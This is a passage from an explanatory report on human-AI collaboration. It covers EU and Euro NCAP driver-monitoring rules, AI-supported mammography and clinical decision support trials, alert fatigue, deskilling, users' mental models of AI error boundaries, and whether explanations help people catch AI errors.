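Neither the EU's rules nor Euro NCAP's protocol gives an error rate for systems on the road. Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to report the share of real cases that their system detects, but that isn't enough to judge its accuracy. Suppose a driver is dangerously distracted in 10 of 1,000 half-minute periods. A system that catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others will give about 59 warnings, of which only 15% are justified. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead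 people to stop using an automated aid.

Even perfect eye tracking can't show what someone is thinking about. A driver can look straight ahead while planning dinner, and a radiologist can look directly at a tumour without recognising it. Alertness doesn't show competence either, since an alert driver may not know how to handle a skid.

### European rules and safety ratings

The EU has required all new cars and vans to have a system that warns distracted drivers since 7 July 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. New models had needed one since 2024. The law sets a minimum, while Euro NCAP awards points for driver monitoring in its voluntary safety rating. According to Auto Express, it used to award two points and now awards 25.

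The table compares the two, using the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) and the protocol from Euro NCAP.

| | EU distraction rule | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as distraction | Looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more | Looking away for 3 to 4 seconds, repeated short glances, phone use |
| Other states | None | Drowsiness, sleep, alcohol or drugs, unresponsiveness |
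| What the car does | Warns the driver | Warns the driver and makes its safety systems react earlier |
| Switching it off | Allowed, but it comes back on at the next start | Must take more than a single quick press |
| Drivers it must work for | Spot checks use drivers without glasses, hats or beards, unless the manufacturer allows them | All skin tones, clear glasses, beards and face masks |

The EU limits can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions, and a separate regulation covers drowsiness. The distraction rule does not require a warning when a driver gazes out of a side window. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) explains that the technology was still immature and interpreting human behaviour is always uncertain. It leaves repeated short glances and mental distraction to a further stage, due by July 2027. A proposed UN regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs'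 *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), is based on the EU's rules.

To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, a car must not only warn a distracted or impaired driver but also start its collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must slow to a safe stop, or at least to below 10 km/h. This is a useful backup if the person monitoring the car has fallen asleep, because it works even if they don't recover in time.

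The EU allows the distraction warning to switch off while the car does all the driving, but only if the automated system has its own suitable driver monitoring. A driver may then be able to watch a film without constant warnings.

### Privacy and surveillance at work

The camera inside the car is the most contentious part of the new EU rules, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*. A system that can detect drunkenness or illness produces information that insurers, employers or the police might want. Drivers may also object to a camera watching their face on every journey, whatever happens to the images.

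Supporters can point to the European Commission's estimate that distraction causes 10% to 30% of road crashes in Europe, although this doesn't show how many of them a warning would prevent. The rules also require the system to work without identifying the driver, keep only the data it needs, and process them within a closed system. These limits address much of the concern about stored images, but not the objection to being watched at all. Drivers who object can switch off the warning, but the camera may keep running in some cars because manufacturers can choose whether to let drivers disable the whole system or only its warnings.

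Employees may have less choice. The EU's distraction rule covers the system built into the vehicle, so a delivery company can still install a second camera for its own purposes if data protection and employment law allow it. A hospital could track radiologists' eyes to detect fatigue, then use the recordings to judge their performance.

An employer who wants only to prevent accidents could process the signals on the spot, delete them right away and use them only to suggest a break or call in a second reader. The employer could also occasionally insert a known error into the AI's output and check whether the monitor catches it. This would test the monitor's performance directly, without filming anyone's face, and give them some practice at finding errors. But it would still produce a record of each worker's mistakes, so staff would need to know who can see it and whether it can be used against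 them.

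## How does an AI make up for a human's weaknesses?

An AI can advise a person while they decide, take over part of their work, or check their decisions. In breast screening, an AI can advise the radiologist by marking a suspicious spot before they reach a verdict. It might take over part of the work by clearing the easiest images so that no radiologist has to look at them. When used as a check, it alerts the radiologist only if they clear an image that the AI rated as suspicious.

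When an AI checks a person's decisions, it monitors the person instead of the other way round. Software doesn't get bored, but the person still has to read the alert, accept it and change the decision. Zahedi and Kambhampati stress that help from an AI works only if the person recognises it as help. They found that research on AI helping people pays less attention to what helping requires of the AI than to whether people understand the help.

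### Advice while the person decides

AI advice helps most clearly when people have to spot something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials of an AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, when doctors look for adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of those examined with the AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. In the other trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the smaller trial came mainly from adenomas under 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

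Advice has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In a randomised trial covered by the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even though it scored 92% on its own. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace doctors in a clinic, because a written case already contains facts that they would have to get from the patient.

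The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues produced an estimate for diagnostic accuracy that was too imprecise to use. It found a gain of 4.9 percentage points on scores that combine diagnosis and treatment (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1), but this figure rests on only two studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Doctors saved no time overall. Their notes improved, but about 26% to 36% contained factual errors. Where studies also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did not always beat it. A larger meta-analysis co-authored by Feuerriegel pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found a small improvement in diagnostic accuracy (g = 0.20).

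Advice can also change how cautious people are. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports a test in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. The share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. The developers had set the AI up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its advice may have made the radiologists too reluctant to flag cancer in a set with so many cases.

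### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is repetitive work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, while programmes struggle to find enough staff. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could do some of this work by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

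Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read the images. For scores of 8 and above, the AI had also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to display these marks only at the end of their reading.
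4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

The table combines their results with those in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). False alarms are recalls minus cancers found.

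| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, with seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence because the trial was large and took place in a working screening programme.

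The percentage that rose from 73.8% to 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared before the next screening. It rises when fewer cancers appear between screenings, but also when screening finds more cancers that would not have appeared in that time. The rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, while some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. This suggests useful early detection, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer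 or unnecessary treatment.

The AI helped in all three ways. It took over the second radiologist's role for about nine examinations in ten, advised through its risk score, and checked the radiologists' work with marks shown at the end. The help still went mainly from the AI to the radiologists, because a person read every examination and made every decision. Sending the riskiest examinations to a second radiologist resembles deferral, but the AI was adding a human reading and never decided a case itself. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show which part of the AI's help found the additional cancers. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows an improvement over two radiologists but can't show synergy.

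An AI that did more of the reading might find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. That is about eight more false alarms per 1,000 women, which a radiologist would have to sort out.

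AI already does the whole first step of some screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that checks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. This lets a clinic without an eye specialist screen patients, but nobody reviews the images for cases the AI misses, which were about one in eight in the trial.

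### An AI that checks clinicians

An AI can check a person's work while leaving that work almost unchanged until it detects a problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This procedure worked better than conventional reading.

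Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a checker for general medicine called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and must deal with almost any illness. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officers' notes whenever they finish a section, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision.

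In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the AI tool. For the other half, the AI ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main study period, and its error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

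| Type of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the tool was used, and they often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

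### False alarms and ignored alerts

A more sensitive AI checker can prevent fewer errors if its false alarms lead people to ignore more of its alerts, an effect called *alert fatigue*. Suppose a clinician makes ten serious errors in 100 visits. A less sensitive checker detects eight of them and raises nine false alarms. If the clinician acts on half of the alerts, justified or not, this prevents four errors. A more sensitive checker detects nine errors but raises 27 false alarms. If the clinician now acts on only a third of the alerts, this prevents just three errors.

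Penda faced this problem from the start. An earlier version of its tool gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. When Penda made the checks automatic, testers found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. The tool also required more detailed histories than the clinics could realistically take. Penda fixed the loop and relaxed the standard for histories, but the tool still gave a red alert when vital signs were missing. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

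These changes were not enough. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. At first it was 35% to 40%, both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. Penda then sped up the tool, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach others, and showed clinicians how they ranked at acting on alerts. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest. By the end, though, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved had slipped back.

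Ignoring an alert is sometimes right. One clinician complained that the AI flagged injections despite notes that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with a yellow one and 21% of those that ended with a green tick. Errors were more common after red alerts, but raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of those visits.

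Other unanswered alerts did need a response. A baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

Acting on alerts also takes time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a large difference for a busy clinic.

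### Better notes or better care?

A later randomised trial at Penda could not confirm that fewer errors in the notes lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult with 4,654 whose clinicians did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with AI. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

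Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 634 of those must have been to good advice, because only 82 pieces of advice received a neutral or negative rating. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, so the tool's effect on patients might be larger in a clinic that encourages clinicians to act on alerts.

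*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a more troubling explanation for the gap between notes and outcomes. Health workers in two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients, read feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback also had mixed effects on laboratory testing, leading health workers to drop unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

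The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, so they filtered out little of its bad advice. The AI also received only what the health workers had written down. Its feedback improved when it received the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

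Penda's raters also judged visits from the notes, so some of the drop in errors there may reflect better records rather than better care. But the Nigerian results may not carry over to Penda. The AI in Nigeria gave an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient instead of reserving its strongest warnings for serious problems, and the health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor.

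### Do people lose skills when an AI always helps?

People who get constant help from an AI may lose skills, as people who monitor automation can. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of endoscopists who began to use AI routinely. When they worked without AI, their adenoma detection rate was 28.4% before the change and 22.4% after it.

The review treats this result as a reason for further research rather than proof of lost skill, because comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. For example, the later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists might have had less time for each examination. A comparison with endoscopists who never used AI over the same period would help rule out these explanations. The study also can't show how long any loss would last.

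If the six-point drop is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable. In the two randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 9 and 14 points, so endoscopists might still find more adenomas with AI than they did before they had it. But they would find fewer than before during a software failure or after moving to a hospital without the system. They might also be less likely to notice a growth that the AI missed.

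An AI that checks people's decisions may harm their skills less than one that constantly gives advice, because they have to decide before it responds. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first check of some part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. But the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, and they always knew the AI was checking. Penda could test how much they had learned by hiding the alerts for a few weeks while still recording them, and having doctors examine some of the same patients.

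## What must a person understand about the AI that helps them?

Zahedi and Kambhampati argue that an AI's help works only when the person recognises it as help. If so, the person needs some idea of the AI's goals, abilities and weaknesses. This idea is a *mental model*, and it can be badly mistaken. A radiologist who believes that an AI looks only for fractures may dismiss its correct warning about a tumour as a glitch.

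### Where the person expects the AI to fail

An AI's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A person's idea of that boundary determines when they accept the AI's advice, so an update that moves the boundary can do harm even if it makes the AI more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

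Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and the old version of an AI makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor accepts its advice on elderly patients, checks the rest and catches 40 of the errors, so ten get through. The new version makes only 20 errors, all on elderly patients. If the doctor keeps the same habits, all 20 get through, so the team makes twice as many errors as before even though the AI makes fewer than half as many.

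Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead choose a calculation that was always right but earned nothing. Accepting every answer would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

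Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update only removed errors, for example if Marvin was still wrong on small blue squares but now right on large ones. If the update introduced new errors, teams did worse than those whose AI never changed, because workers had to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

The *compatibility score* of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the hospital example, it is (950 − 20) / 950, or 98%. The score is high, but the 20 new errors fall where the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish a *globally compatible* update, which adds no new errors, from a *locally compatible* one, which adds none where a particular person trusts the AI.

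Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models scored better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier ones had. Few real updates start from a model trained on 200 examples, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. As a remedy, the researchers changed the training loss to

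L_c = L + λ · 1{old version right} · L,

where L is the usual loss on a case and λ sets the extra penalty for a new error. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible at little cost in performance, but very high compatibility could cost a lot.

People also find some error boundaries easier to learn than others. The workers learned Marvin's error boundary more easily when it involved few features and Marvin always failed on the same kind of object. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. In its user study, researchers made an AI fail in particular battle situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could draw the enemy away with their own units, so the AI never faced the situation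 it couldn't handle.

### Acting as the person expects

An AI can make itself easier to understand by fitting its behaviour to the person's mental model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about AI systems that plan sequences of actions, describes three ways to do this. Behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to what the person expected, *predictable* if the first steps leave few ways to finish, and *legible* if the early steps reveal the goal. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) traces the formal definition of legibility to work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa in 2013.

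Suppose a robot delivers medicine on a ward laid out as a grid. Room A is two squares right of the robot and one up, and room B is two squares straight up. The robot is going to A and has three equally short routes: right-right-up, right-up-right and up-right-right.

| First step | Rooms it could be heading for by a shortest route | Shortest ways to finish the trip to A |
|---|---|---|
| Up | A or B | 1 |
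| Right | A | 2 |

All three routes are explicable to a nurse who expects the robot to take a shortest route. If the nurse knows the robot is going to A, starting upwards is more predictable because it leaves only one shortest route. If the nurse doesn't know the destination, starting to the right is more legible because it rules out B.

Sometimes the robot has a good reason to do something unexpected, such as avoiding a direct route where its arm might hit a wall. It can then either take a route that is worse for it but looks sensible to the nurse, or take the better route and explain why.

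### Changing what the person expects

An explanation can correct the person's mental model so that the AI's behaviour makes sense. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a search problem, in which the AI compares its model of the task with the person's and looks for the smallest correction that would make its plan the best one in the person's model.

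One example is Fetch, a robot that can topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before moving. To deliver a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know that Fetch can topple sees no reason for it to tuck in its arm.

The person doesn't know three facts: the robot must tuck in its arm to move, it must crouch to move, and tucking in its arm also makes it crouch. The table shows what happens if the robot tells the person only one of them.

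| What the robot tells the person | Plan the person then expects | Does the robot's plan make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| Moving requires crouching | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, the robot doesn't seem to crouch |
| Tucking also makes it crouch | Pick up, move, put down | No, tucking still looks unnecessary |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

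The last row is the *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest correction to the person's model that leaves no better plan in it than the robot's. Stating all three facts would also work but would give the person more to take in.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later find out that moving requires crouching, but not that tucking already makes the robot crouch, they will expect a separate crouch and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no further correction can invalidate.

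The method assumes that the AI has an accurate copy of the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the AI can. The AI might explain what an unfamiliar user already knows and leave out what they need.

Fetch's explanation at least accurately describes how the robot works, whereas a language model's fluent explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns against training systems to produce whatever explanations make users happy, because people can be satisfied with misleading ones.

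### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In early experiments, explanations seemed to make human-AI teams more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have been more accurate than the team in all the recent studies they compared. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy in those studies just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

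They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when an expert wrote them. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

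Experiments with language models have found a similar problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the assistant's right and wrong answers.

| What the assistant gave | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
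|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people may be less easily misled on ordinary questions. Most participants never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

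Some of the assistant's wrong answers came with explanations that contained a contradiction. In one, the assistant claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People followed 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

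This fits a finding from five earlier experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Checking an answer is easy when it means comparing two population figures, but checking a page of unfamiliar physics may be as hard as solving the problem.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately tested people who could not easily check an AI's answers. They gave high school graduates eight very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and one group saw the AI's *reasoning trace*, the text a model generates before it answers.

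| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. They were also as accurate overall as people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuaded people whether or not the answer was right, and that only arguments on both sides helped them tell the difference. People who saw both sides were the least likely to accept wrong answers, which matters if such mistakes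 are serious. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from seeing no explanation could easily be chance.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of these judgments were correct.

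### Confidence displays, prompts and practice

Showing the AI's confidence is simpler than explaining its answer. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations added little when people could already see the AI's confidence. Every AI-assisted group saw it, so the experiment didn't measure how much the confidence display itself helped. In another study, summarised by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores made people's trust in the AI more appropriate but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

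The wording of an AI's explanations can also convey how much to trust it. Toyota Research Institute's *You Complete Me* reports that people who identified objects with an AI assistant relied on it more when its explanations used "embracing" language and less when they used "distancing" language. Such wording helps only if it matches the AI's real ability on the case at hand.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested whether changing how a language model presents its advice helps people decide when to follow it. Its 400 participants answered logic and counting questions alone, then again after seeing advice. Some saw a reminder to check the advice, others saw its uncertain words highlighted, and others saw reasoning that left them to work out the answer. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing advice that was right half the time. If they had switched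 only when the advice was right, they would have reached 62%. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy, although the reminder improved the balance between following good and bad advice on logic questions.

*Cognitive forcing* goes further by making people think before they can accept an AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

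Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" questions brought no further benefit, though people rated them as more helpful. This is another sign that user ratings are a poor way to choose between designs.

Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce the bias they pick up from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three ways of doing this failed when the recommendations were about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Even if a prompt makes someone stop and think, they still need enough knowledge to recognise an error.

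People can gain some of that knowledge through practice with feedback. The workers in the Marvin game learned the AI's error boundary because they saw the result of every decision. Toyota Research Institute found that people could tell where an assistant was an expert and adjust their reliance to improve the team's results. Pooled evidence on feedback is more mixed. An incompatible update to the AI can also make what people have learned misleading.

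### Does each direction need only one kind of understanding?

In ATSA, Gao and colleagues match AI interpretability to cases where an AI helps a person, and human interpretability to cases where a person helps an AI. The evidence supports the need for both kinds of interpretability, but not such a neat division between the two cases.

A person who monitors an AI also has to understand it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers who used AI coding agents mostly considered what happens when everything goes as planned, and seldom analysed or evaluated the agent's process and output. A sensor that checked whether they were looking at the screen would not have shown them which unusual cases the agent had overlooked. A person who knows the AI's error boundary can concentrate on the places where it is likely to fail.

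An AI that advises a person also needs to know about them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes two models it needs. One represents the person's goals and abilities, so that the AI can offer suitable help. The other represents what the person believes about the AI, so that it can act as the person expects or correct those beliefs. Fetch needed the second model to find the smallest useful explanation. Knowing a person's weaknesses can also help, as in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with an AI trained to do well on images that people find hard.

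Deferral doesn't fit the pairing well either. In another of Hemmer and colleagues' experiments, people judged images that an AI had passed to them, and they did about equally well whether or not they knew that the AI had chosen the images. They didn't have to judge the AI itself. The AI needed a record of their past answers but didn't need their heart rate.

What each side needs to know depends more on the decisions it has to make than on the direction of help:

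| Arrangement | What the person needs to know about the AI | What the AI needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes cases to a person | Little, if they judge each case themselves | How accurate they are on each kind of case |
| Person monitors the AI | Where it fails and what it is doing now | Whether they are ready to take over, if it may need them to |
| AI advises a person | When its advice tends to be wrong | What they already know and where they make mistakes |
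| AI checks a person's work | Which alerts deserve attention | What they decided and why |

Gao and colleagues don't rule out this mutual need. In ATSA, a team's shared understanding includes its members' abilities and current state, regardless of who is helping whom. The pairing is therefore more useful for setting priorities than for listing requirements. It works best when a car may have to hand control to its driver within seconds, which makes the driver's state critical, and when a person is free to reject an AI adviser's suggestions, which makes the person's understanding of the error boundary critical.

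## What changes when each helps the other?

When a doctor and an AI share responsibility for a treatment plan, each can draft some of it, question the other's parts and take over where the other is weaker. This peer-to-peer approach suits tasks with many steps better than a task like labelling a single X-ray, which leaves little room for taking turns. Most of the bidirectional systems in Zahedi and Kambhampati's survey deal with planning or scheduling. They help through communication and coordinated action.

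### When to speak and what to ask

Every message takes time and may interrupt the other member's work, so each member has to judge when one is worth sending. The survey describes CommPlan, a framework for robots that share a workspace with a person. It plans the robot's movements and messages together, because either can solve the same problem. For example, a robot about to reach for the same tool as a colleague could announce its move, ask what the colleague is doing or pick up something else. Other systems ask questions to find out how the person understands the task.

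A person may also reject the AI's suggestion and ask why it didn't suggest a particular alternative. The answer is a *contrastive explanation*, which compares the AI's choice with that alternative. It can be shorter than an explanation like the robot Fetch's, which has to show that a plan beats every alternative.

### A fire chief disagrees with a planner

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning system that also uses the person's alternative as a clue to what that person wants. In the paper's example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, has to put out a small fire.

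1. **Suggestion.** The system proposes a plan in which the chief sends small fire engines and addresses the media.
2. **Alternative.** The chief wants to send both small and big engines, post on social media and address the media as well.
3. **Explanation.** No plan with all four actions works in the system's model. It explains that a social media post rules out a separate address, because journalists will pick up the news from the post.
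4. **Revision.** The system uses the chief's four actions to suggest a new plan.

For step 3, the system looks for the smallest set of corrections E to the chief's model M_H such that

no plan containing the chief's actions reaches the goal in M_H + E.

The chief also doesn't know that the two kinds of engine can't go out together. Either fact alone would rule out the alternative, so the system explains only one.

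Step 4 can work in three ways:

| Method | What the chief gets | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
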